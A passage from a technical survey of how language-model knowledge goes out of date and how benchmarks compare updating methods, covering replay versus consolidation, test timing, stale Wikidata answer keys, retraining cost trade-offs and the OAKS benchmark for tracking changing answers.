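To get faster updates without making the model forget history, Zhao and Zhu also tried shuffling the older records and keeping only the recent ones in order. This model answered questions about both periods well and needed 16–44% fewer steps to update than a fully shuffled one. They also gave Gemma 2 9B, an existing model with nine billion weights, brief extra training on a similar mixture. Its accuracy on questions about current facts that didn't mention a date rose from 42% to 98%, and it learned later changes in 1.3 times fewer steps than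 the original model. Real web text is much less orderly than these records, since a page from 2024 may repeat a biography from 2010, and nobody has yet tested the method on a full web crawl.

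## How the design of a test changes which updating method wins

The two benchmarks from Jang and colleagues gave conflicting results for replay, but they differed in too many ways to show why. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) found that even within a single benchmark, replay won or lost depending on the month of the test and the rank of its LoRA adapter (the matrices added to the model).

Choi took 4,739 changed facts from Wikidata, dated from January 2024 to December 2025, and trained Llama-3.2-1B on them month by month. Most of them concern athletes' teams. The main comparison is between two methods:

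- **Cumulative replay** trains an adapter every month on all the changes so far.
- **Periodic consolidation** does this only every six months, with an adapter of rank 64. A second adapter, of rank 8, learns each new month's changes on their own.

Consolidation takes less computing time than replay because it repeats old facts less often. If each month's facts count as one unit of training, replay trains on 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 units over 24 months. Consolidation trains on 84 units, with 6 + 12 + 18 + 24 = 60 in its four large updates and 24 in the monthly ones. The ratio is 3.6, close to the 3.5 that Choi measured in computing time.

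### Month 23 or month 24

Choi's main score is *retention*, the accuracy on multiple-choice questions about all the months so far. With consolidation, retention rises every sixth month and then falls. It averaged 97.3% in months 6, 12, 18 and 24, when the model had just trained on its whole history again. It averaged 86.8% in the other 20 months, probably because each small update disturbed what the model had learned from earlier ones.

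Replay at rank 8 was 4.9 points ahead in month 23, but consolidation was 13.1 points ahead in month 24, so the method recommended would have depended on which of those months the study ended in.

A time-averaged score removes this dependence on the last month. If R(t) is retention in month t, the score is

average retention = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(24)) / 24

Consolidation's weighted average is (4 × 97.3 + 20 × 86.8) / 24, or about 88.5%. Replay at rank 8 averaged 84.6%, so consolidation led by about 4 points rather than 13.

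Scores from the final month alone can also hide a difference. Choi tried consolidating every 3, 6 and 12 months. All three schedules consolidate in month 24, the final month, and scored about 96.9% there, but their averages were 94.3%, 88.5% and 81.3%, respectively.

The average is also biased toward older facts, because facts from month 1 count in all 24 monthly scores, while facts from month 24 count in only one. Facts from month 1 also make up all of R(1), while those from month 24 are a small part of R(24). As a result, the first month has about 90 times the weight of the last, so someone who mainly needs recent facts should also look at the results for those facts separately.

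### A larger adapter for replay

Rank 8 is conventional for LoRA, but it leaves replay little room to store thousands of facts. Choi kept the consolidation method fixed and raised the rank of the replay adapter. The table shows consolidation's lead over replay in percentage points. Negative numbers mean replay was ahead.

| Rank of replay adapter | Lead in month 24 | Average lead | Months in which consolidation led |
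|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +13.1 | +4.0 | 15 of 24 |
| 16 | +6.9 | −2.5 | 10 |
| 32 | +1.6 | −6.7 | 6 |
| 64 | −0.6 | −9.1 | 4 |
| 72 | −0.4 | −9.3 | 1 |

At ranks 16 and 32, the method that wins in the last month is not the one that wins on average. At ranks 64 and 72, the methods appear tied in the last month, although replay was about nine points better on average. The gap between the two columns stays between 8 and 10 points at every rank, so the timing of the test and the size of the adapter are separate problems.

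The reversal also appeared on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where, on average, consolidation beat rank-8 replay by 5.0 points but lost to rank-72 replay by 11.6 points. The wording of the questions also affected which method won. At rank 16, replay scored higher than consolidation on the sentences used in training (91.1% to 88.5%) but lower on paraphrases (79.7% to 81.4%).

A higher rank lowered replay's accuracy on unchanged facts, from 73.9% at rank 8 to 68.2% at rank 72. Consolidation did worse still, at 64.6%, so its only lasting advantage is that it uses fewer resources.

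Choi proposes that researchers choose the test dates, the range of adapter sizes and the question wordings before they run a comparison. They would then call a method better only if it leads at every combination, and otherwise report where each method wins and what resources it uses. The rule is strict enough that neither method would qualify as the winner here, because consolidation beat even rank-72 replay in month 6. But it would have prevented the original mistake Choi admits to making, concluding from a comparison with rank-8 replay that consolidation was better and used fewer resources.

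The evidence comes from small models and one kind of fact, and Choi ran each of the three middle ranks only once. On Llama-3.2-3B, consolidation's lead over rank-8 replay shrank to 0.6 points, and Choi did not try rank 72, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

These two faults affect only adaptation benchmarks, since an evaluation-only benchmark has no update timing or adapter size to choose. TemporalWiki partly avoids them because Jang and colleagues reported results for every month, so readers can see that the best method changed. But they tried each method in only one configuration.

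### Testing old updates again

The delay between an update and its test can matter even more than the month. Choi also tried WISE, a method that edits single facts into a model. All 200 edits worked when Choi tested each one immediately. After the last edit, accuracy across all 200 was 39% when the edits covered six kinds of fact and 33% when they all concerned sports teams, compared with about 40% for the unedited model. In the sports-team case, the model gave the same answer to 80% of the questions. This result may reflect how Choi set up WISE as well as the method itself.

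*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such delays. It edits facts into a model one after another and regularly retests all the earlier ones. A fact's age, Δ, is the number of edits made since its own, and the forgetting curve F(Δ) is the accuracy on facts of that age. The half-life is the age at which accuracy has fallen to half of F(0). A method that starts at 80% accuracy and falls to 40% after 300 further edits has a half-life of 300. An average over all the facts could not distinguish this method from one that fails on half of its edits immediately and keeps the rest.

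### Looking facts up instead

Choi also left the weights unchanged and let the model retrieve facts from an index. Average retention was 99.9%, higher than with any trained method. The index grew from 1,955 to 11,698 entries over the two years, and retrieval lowered accuracy on unrelated trivia questions by about five points. The model only had to choose among options, which is easier than writing the answer, so users would probably see retention below 99.9%.

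Mixing the two approaches did not remove the need for a large index. Retrieving old facts and using an adapter for recent ones gave 98.8% retention but required 11,551 entries. Using an adapter for old facts and retrieving recent ones required only 147 entries, but retention fell to 74.6%. The small index may be partly due to measuring at month 24, which has exactly 147 changed facts. Just before a consolidation, an index of all changes since the previous one would hold about 1,000 entries.

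### Real changes expire and invented ones conflict

A test is contaminated if a model learned its answers before the test began. All adaptation benchmarks made from real changes eventually become contaminated, as TemporalWiki now is for recent models. To avoid this, Choi chose models whose training cutoffs came before the first month of changes, but this excludes most newer models.

Contamination means something different in a benchmark used only for evaluation. If a new model has read that Burnham replaced Starmer, the test is supposed to detect that knowledge. The benchmark needs newer questions to remain informative, but the old ones still validly measure what the model knows. The answers become misleading only if the model has memorised the test itself.

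Researchers often look for contamination by checking whether scores fall after a model's cutoff, but *Test of Time* showed that rewording the questions can hide the fall. For an adaptation benchmark, it is safer to ask the questions before the update, as Seo and colleagues did.

Some benchmarks avoid contamination by using invented changes. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that these changes conflict with too much of what a model has already learned. For example, one existing test moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. The names "United Kingdom" and "Europe" appear together in 120,340 Wikipedia articles, and the edit leaves it unclear whether British teams can still play in the European football championship. After edits to such closely linked pairs, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 18% of related questions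 correctly.

Adding examples of unaffected facts to the training can reduce the damage. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama on 100 invented edits alone, its accuracy on unaffected facts fell from 54% to 10%. With the added examples, it was 52%. But a low score on an invented edit could still come from the contradiction rather than a weakness in the updating method.

### Simulating the years 2030 to 2035

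Zheng and colleagues built ParallelEvents to avoid both problems. It describes 41 fictional events between 2030 and 2035, including natural disasters, a British general election and the 2034 football World Cup. The researchers took the structure of similar real events from Wikidata and had a language model fill it with new details. They kept details already known about the future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament.

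Annotators then checked that the details were consistent, for example that a typhoon's wind speed matched its severity and that no two disasters struck the same place at the same time. They discarded and regenerated about 27% of the events and corrected 35% of the entities in those they accepted. The whole process took about 350 hours.

The main experiment adds 542 facts to a model and tests it with 1,314 questions of three kinds. Some ask for a stated fact, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Others require chaining about three facts, and the rest ask about likely but unstated consequences of the facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B. The IKE method retrieves facts and puts them in the prompt.

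| Method | Stated facts | Chains of facts | Consequences | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE, 32 facts in the prompt | 96 | 44 | 41 | 64 |
| IKE, all 542 facts in the prompt | 93 | 53 | 29 | 62 |
| Synapse | 88 | 44 | 84 | 74 |
| Synapse, 10 facts in the prompt | 99 | 55 | 77 | 80 |

Synapse is Zheng and colleagues' own training method. GPT-4.1 writes news articles about the events, and the model trains on them with its usual next-word objective. It then trains on pairs of answers, a preferred one (w) and a rejected one (r), with the loss

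Loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(r)/p₀(r)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p₀ is that probability before this stage of training, β is a constant and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Each rejected answer is either outdated, made up or a needless refusal. In 40% of the pairs about events, the question has no known answer and refusing is the preferred response. Half of the pairs in the final mixture are about other subjects, which protects general ability much as replay does.

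Synapse's overall lead depends on the mix of questions. Without retrieval, it did worse than IKE on stated facts. On chains of facts, it tied with IKE's standard setting and lost to IKE with all 542 facts, so a baseline's settings change the ranking here as well. The lead comes from the questions about consequences. Synapse's training included questions of this type, though not the same kinds of consequence, and the prompt-based methods refused to answer 44% of these questions. Part of Synapse's lead may therefore come from refusing less often.

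Refusals were even more common with methods that retrieve facts by following links in a graph. Llama refused 73% of the questions and answered 17% correctly. Zheng and colleagues write in one place that it refused even when the relevant facts were present, and in another that these methods often failed to retrieve them. The 73% figure does not separate these two problems, although the first calls for different training and the second for better search. The dates in the questions may also lead to refusals, because a model whose training implies that it is 2024 could reasonably decline to say who won a tournament in 2034.

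Simulated events provide a test that no current model has seen and that works for models with any cutoff. If the events leak into training data, the researchers can shift the dates and reshuffle the details. The test is less realistic, though, because real updates arrive as a stream of partial and contradictory reports, while ParallelEvents supplies consistent facts. The published experiments also add those facts all at once, so they can't reveal a sawtooth pattern or gradual forgetting. Because the events are invented, nobody can check the predicted consequences against what happened, and an answer counts as correct if the authors consider it plausible.

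ParallelEvents is also useful only for adaptation. A model can't go out of date about events that never took place, so an evaluation-only benchmark has to use real changes.

### When the answer key is out of date

A test's reference answers can also be out of date. Jiang and colleagues took questions with changeable answers from five popular tests and used automated search to find the current answers on 19 July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the reference answers no longer matched. One test still listed China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. Reviewers judged about 90% of the search results they checked to be accurate, so some of the mismatches are probably search errors.

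An old answer key penalizes the most current models most, so it can make a new model look worse than an outdated one. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer that the search had found, but was marked wrong, on 17–24% of these questions, compared with 9–15% for the older Llama-2-7B.

Outdated answer keys are mainly a problem for evaluation-only benchmarks. In an adaptation benchmark, the answers need to match the training text, so a key for September 2021 remains correct for a model updated on text from that month. Evaluation-only benchmarks can avoid the problem by dating their answers, as DynamicTempLAMA does for each quarter.

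Other answers are already wrong when researchers collect them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used Wikidata for part of a test that estimates a model's size from the number of obscure facts it knows. Li checked Wikidata's answers to the obscure questions against Wikipedia and other sources. The table shows how often the answers passed for some of the relations.

| Kind of fact | Passed the check | Typical problem |
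|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | None |
| Founding year | about 95% | A different date taken from the entry |
| Founder | 75% | An organisation instead of a person |
| Sculptor | about 70% | The foundry that cast the sculpture |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the original story |
| Headquarters | 25% | The company's former location |

About 75% of the headquarters questions were out of date. For example, Wikidata still placed Roku, a maker of streaming devices, in Los Gatos, though the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. The rates are rough, because Li made only about 120 checks in total, and entries on well-known subjects are probably more accurate. But the pattern is a problem for tests of change, because Wikidata was most reliable on rivers and founding years, which hardly ever change, and least reliable on headquarters, which do.

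Stale entries affect both kinds of benchmark. If two snapshots still place Roku in Los Gatos after its move to San Jose, TemporalWiki's procedure can label the fact Unchanged. An update that teaches the model the new location may then look like forgetting. An evaluation-only test based on the same stale entry would mark a current model wrong and an outdated one right.

When Li corrected errors in the answer key, the questions proved easier than they had seemed, because some models' right answers had been marked wrong. Researchers can catch some errors by screening the records first. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a test of 8,746 changes of office-holder, with checks for posts that were vacant or had more than one holder.

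The edit history can help with screening. WiDiff, a tool by Cortés and colleagues, compares every version of a Wikidata entry with the one before and records changes to values, dates, sources and ranks, along with who made them. Two monthly snapshots show only that a value is different, while the history could show that someone vandalised the entry and another editor restored it a day later. A benchmark builder could drop such cases, or keep only changes whose start date falls in the right month.

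But the history often lacks the reason for a change. Wikidata's editors can mark a statement as deprecated, but they give a reason only 35% of the time. They give one for 4% of the statements they mark as preferred, usually that the value is more precise, not that it is more recent. WiDiff also can't show a move that nobody entered in Wikidata, such as Roku's. To find those, researchers need an outside source, like the official conversion table that Phan and Nguyen used for Vietnam's provinces.

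## The argument for measuring drift separately

DynamicTempLAMA measures whether a model is outdated and leaves the updating to others. The argument for treating this measurement as a separate problem has three premises:

- Deciding whether and when to update a model requires a measure that does not presuppose an update.
- Adaptation benchmarks do not supply that measure. Their scores are relative to their own starting model, their test facts are chosen to match their training text, and they require access to a model's weights.
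- Drift varies by model and by subject, so a cutoff date cannot stand in for it.

Margatina and colleagues come close to stating the premise about update decisions. They write that developers would ideally know exactly when a model's knowledge has "expired", so that they could adapt it. The other two premises are reconstructions. Margatina and colleagues say that TemporalWiki focuses on supplying text for updates while they focus on evaluation, but they do not say that TemporalWiki cannot measure drift. They object to finetuning a model under test, but they are criticizing TempLAMA, not TemporalWiki. They also recommend their own test sets for evaluating updating methods, so they do not argue for a strict separation.

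### Deciding whether an update is worth it

Whether to update a model depends on how many answers the update would correct and how many it would break. In an invented example, a model answers 10,000 queries a month and gets 500 wrong because the facts have changed and the other 9,500 right. An update would correct 60% of the 500, or 300 answers, and break 3% of the 9,500, or 285 answers, for a net gain of 15.

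If d is the share of queries about changed facts and b is the share of the other answers that the update breaks, then

net gain = 10,000 × [0.60 × d − b × (1 − d)]

The table shows the net gain for different values of d and b.

| Queries about changed facts (d) | b = 1% | b = 3% | b = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +22 | −174 | −370 |
| 5% | +205 | +15 | −175 |
| 10% | +510 | +330 | +150 |

A developer who knows only that an update breaks 3% of the model's answers about unchanged facts can't tell whether it would produce a net loss of 174 correct answers or a net gain of 330. If the developer knows only that 5% of queries concern changed facts, the result could be anything from a loss of 175 to a gain of 205. Developers can estimate d, the share of queries about changed facts, by testing the current model. Estimating b, the share of other answers an update breaks, and the 60% correction rate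 requires updating a model and testing it again, as adaptation benchmarks do.

Real updates don't always make older answers worse overall. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, the net effect on multiple-choice questions about events before the cutoff ranged from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.4, depending on the model. An update that also improves older answers is worth making at any level of drift, unless it costs too much.

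Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, include that cost. They choose the schedule of updates that minimises

total cost = e × N × ( α × number of updates + sum of monthly error rates )

Here e is the cost of one wrong answer, N is the number of answers a month, and α is the cost of an update divided by e × N. Suppose the update in the example costs as much as 2,000 wrong answers, so α is 0.2. With a net gain of 15 answers a month, the update would take 133 months to pay for itself. If 10% of queries concerned changed facts, the net gain would be 330 answers a month, and the update would pay for itself in about six months.

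Detecting drift is not enough to justify an update. Regol and colleagues found that systems that retrain whenever they detect a shift do so far too often when retraining is expensive. Their method forecasts the errors of the current model and of models not yet trained. It did better than the alternatives on seven classification datasets, but it needs data from past updates as well as a measure of drift, because it learns from an initial period in which researchers retrain the model at every step. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models (2023)* also weighs the loss from keeping a stale model against the expense of retraining, and warns that frequent retraining may bring only marginal improvement.

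Some evidence favors retraining on a fixed schedule, which doesn't depend on measuring drift. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining at regular intervals with retraining when errors rose or a statistical detector found a change. Each policy was allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the regular schedule was significantly more accurate after both sudden and gradual changes, by 8.6 to 16 points on artificial data. The error trigger used most of its retrainings on random noise before the change, and the detector missed gradual changes. The triggered policies did better only when the data alternated between two states.

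These results come from small linear classifiers that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, so they may not carry over to language models. They are still a good reason not to time updates by a noisy alarm. But Dasari set the interval by dividing the length of the data stream by the number of updates allowed, so the results only show how to space a given number of updates. How many updates are worth making still depends on how fast the model gets worse.

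Dasari also examined a set of credit-card and other payment records in which 190 of 428 input features had shifted significantly, but the model's accuracy didn't fall consistently. A drift measure used to decide whether to update a model should therefore track the model's answers as well as changes in the data.

### Using an adaptation benchmark without the update

TemporalWiki can already measure drift to some extent. Anyone can run its tests on a model that was never updated, as Jang and colleagues did with Initial. Their grid of update months and test months also shows how a model updated only through September handles facts from October, November and December.

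Jang and colleagues divide by the perplexity of the starting model, Initial, only when they test ordinary text. For the Wikidata facts they publish absolute perplexities, so drift can be measured without updating the model, by dividing Initial's perplexity on changed facts by its perplexity on unchanged facts. This ratio is 0.94 in September, 1.17 in October, 1.20 in November and 1.26 in December. It rises every month, as one would expect from a model going out of date, and the unchanged facts provide some control for months with harder facts. The evidence is weak, because each month has different facts and the unnatural format affects the two groups differently.

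Access to weights doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of benchmark either. Updating a model requires its weights, but running TemporalWiki's tests requires only token probabilities, which DynamicTempLAMA also needs. Only benchmarks that grade written answers, such as FreshQA, work on models whose only available output is text.

The way TemporalWiki selects facts is a stronger reason for a separate test. TemporalWiki keeps a changed fact only if the subject's Wikipedia article contributed to that month's training text. This is fair to an updating method, because no method can learn a fact that is missing from its training text. But a user may ask about a new coach even if nobody edited the coach's article that month. A test of drift should include that question, but TemporalWiki removes it.

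Researchers also use each kind of benchmark for the other's purpose. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* tested its updated models on Daily Oracle, an evaluation-only benchmark, while Thomas and colleagues tested unmodified models on StreamingQA, which its creators designed for comparing updates. Using Daily Oracle improved the updating study because only about 1% of the benchmark's questions came from articles in the main training set, so the updated models could not have scored well just by memorising those articles.

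Measuring drift and comparing updates are therefore different tasks, but one dataset can sometimes serve both. Its builders would have to choose facts without regard to any particular training text, then mark which ones a model could have learned from each update. Researchers could use all the facts to measure drift and the marked ones to compare updating methods.

### What a cutoff date leaves out

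Developers don't publish a model's cutoff date as a substitute for a drift test. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the date is meant to warn users that later information may be unreliable, and it doesn't guarantee that the model has no information from after that date. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no date, and a system prompt can give a model newer information than its training text does.

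Asking a model for its cutoff date is not a reliable way to learn how out of date it is. PELCRA notes that a model may give a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from long after its training ended. In one of its examples, a model showed no uncertainty when it gave health advice based on older, less protective thresholds.

Even an exact cutoff would be a poor guide to how many answers are wrong. Luu and colleagues found that performance falls much faster on some tasks than on others. Models also differ in how they use what they have learned. Most of the models that had learned about Vietnam's new provinces still tended to name the old ones when a question didn't mention the reform, although they would have seemed up to date from their cutoff dates.

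Because drift varies by subject, the share of outdated answers depends on what people ask. Suppose that 20% of queries are about sport and the model's answers to 15% of these are out of date, while for all other subjects the figure is 2.5%. The overall share is

0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 5%

If half the queries were about sport, it would be 8.75%. This would raise the net gain in the earlier example from 15 answers to about 251, with no change in the model or the facts.

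Existing evaluation-only benchmarks don't provide this overall share. DynamicTempLAMA consists mostly of relations chosen because they change often, and FreshQA gives each type of question equal weight. Their scores can show which subjects have become unreliable, but to get the overall share, a developer would have to weight them by how often users ask about each subject.

How often to repeat the measurement also depends on the subject. Thomas and colleagues used earlier test scores to choose between training on recent text and training on all available text. On general web text, five-year-old scores led to the better choice only 51% of the time, but on medical and scientific papers, old scores were about as useful as recent ones.

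### Telling drift from difficulty and wording

A wrong answer doesn't by itself show that a model has gone out of date. The model may have failed because of how the test sentence was worded, because the question is difficult, or because it never learned the answer.

Dated histories help to separate these cases. Elbadry and colleagues give three wrong answers from a version of Llama 2, for which they use a cutoff of September 2022. All three concern posts that changed hands after that date:

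- Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff. The correct answer was Shapiro.
- Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff. The correct answer was Luis Enrique.
- Asked who coaches the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it named Bilić, who does not appear in the recorded history of the post. The correct answer was Jelavić.

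Only the answer about Pennsylvania went from right to wrong because of a change after the cutoff. The answer about Paris Saint-Germain was already out of date when training ended. The model may have invented the answer about Lokomotiva, or Wikidata may be missing the fact. An accuracy score counts all three the same way, and so would a score based on whether the fact had changed.

Researchers usually control for difficulty by comparing the old model with a newer one on the same material. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. The gap widened over time, and the older model's perplexity on news text became about 30% higher. Holzinger and Colletti average results across models with many training cutoffs, at each distance in time from the cutoff, so that one difficult period does not dominate the result.

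These comparisons create a problem for the argument because they all require models trained on later text. Measuring drift this way therefore still depends on updating a model, though not necessarily the one in use. Developers could use a small reference model or another company's newer model, but any difference might then partly reflect the models' size or design.

Researchers can avoid this problem by marking one saved set of answers against successive answer keys, which the older versions of FreshQA make possible. An answer that was wrong from the start then doesn't count as drift, whether the cause was difficulty, wording or missing knowledge. Some changes to the keys may only correct mistakes, and dated sources can help identify these. Researchers would still need new questions to cover entirely new facts.

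### Frequent retraining

Measuring drift might matter less if developers updated their models often enough, but PELCRA wrote in 2025 that major updates were rare. Even a new release can be out of date, as Claude Fable 5.1 was about the British prime minister.

Dasari tested the extreme case, in which a classifier learns from every new example as it arrives. Across 54 comparisons, no retraining policy did better than never retraining by a practically significant amount, because constant learning had made separate decisions about when to update almost irrelevant.

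Repeated updates harm language models more. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with four billion weights twenty invented facts. One was that "Zorvathine", a fictional metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

When the training text for each fact only repeated the same statement in two formats, the model answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly at the end. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases and questions, it answered 46% correctly. A separate experiment showed that the later updates caused the difference. After ten more facts, the model retained 44–48% accuracy on an earlier fact if the later training used varied examples, and 8–9% if it used repeated statements. The type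 of text used to teach the earlier fact made no clear difference.

Most of the facts contradict ordinary knowledge, so they may be harder to retain than real news. But the experiment shows that how much a model forgets under frequent updates can depend heavily on how developers write the training text. A test based on perplexity could also make a model appear to remember a fact it can no longer use. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, the fact's statement still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training.

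When developers update a model more often, each update has fewer outdated answers to correct, so it can break fewer other answers before it does more harm than good. In the invented example, if only 1% of queries concern facts that have changed since the last update, the next update corrects 60 answers. To be worthwhile, it must break fewer than 60 of the other 9,900, or about 0.6%.

### Looking facts up as they change

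A system that retrieves current text may not need up-to-date weights, but the model still has to work out which statement in that text is current. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with a benchmark called OAKS. A model receives a long text in passages of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after each passage. The correct answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average.

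OAKS has a synthetic part, with about 1,200 questions on texts of 65 passages, and a part based on 39 novels, with 870 multiple-choice questions. Annotators familiar with the novels checked their questions at every step. Kim and colleagues tested 14 models, which averaged 39.4% on the synthetic texts and 57.5% on the novels. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the synthetic texts, at 66.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the novels, at 76.7%. The models did worst on questions whose answers changed most often, averaging 33.3% on the synthetic texts and 53.0% on the novels.

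In these tests, the models normally received all the text so far, or as much as fitted in their input. Retrieving only the 30 most relevant passages instead changed the average score by less than one point at each level of difficulty. On the synthetic texts, retrieval raised the score of a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 24.7% to 32.4%, but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 66.3% to 51.3%. Three systems that build and revise a memory as they read scored 20.8–31.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, all below simple retrieval. One of them, MemAgent, slightly outperformed retrieval on the questions with the most changes, by 29.1% to 27.5%.

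Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors by when they occurred. A *late* error comes after the correct answer changes but before the model first gives the new one. A *distracted* error comes after the model has given the current answer. A *missed* error comes in a period when the model never gave the correct answer before that answer changed again. The table shows each kind of error as a percentage of all answers on the synthetic texts.

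| Model | Missed | Distracted | Late | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 7.0 | 31.8 | 5.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3 | 28.3 | 6.2 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 10.4 | 37.0 | 9.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.2 | 34.0 | 6.9 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15.1 | 38.8 | 8.6 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.3 | 26.5 | 5.4 | 37.8 |

Distraction caused far more errors than delay. Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS were almost equally accurate, but Gemma 3 missed whole periods twice as often, while GPT-OSS more often found the current answer and then lost it. Reasoning greatly reduced missed periods but slightly increased distraction. When the correct answer had not changed, the models still switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time on average.

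OAKS is a harder test than many real searches. A news article usually has a date, and a search system can rank recent articles first, whereas a reader of a novel has to follow the plot. The models tested are also from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The results show that supplying new text does not guarantee a current answer, but they do not establish that outdated weights caused the errors.

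Evidence on retrieval from real facts is mixed. Choi achieved almost perfect retention with retrieval, but the index kept growing and the system lost some accuracy on unrelated questions. Dai and colleagues found that accuracy on later news questions kept falling even with retrieved articles. If retrieval works well, the knowledge in the weights matters less, but developers still need to test whether the whole system gives current answers. They can do that with an evaluation-only benchmark that grades written answers, because it works whether an answer came from the weights or from a search.
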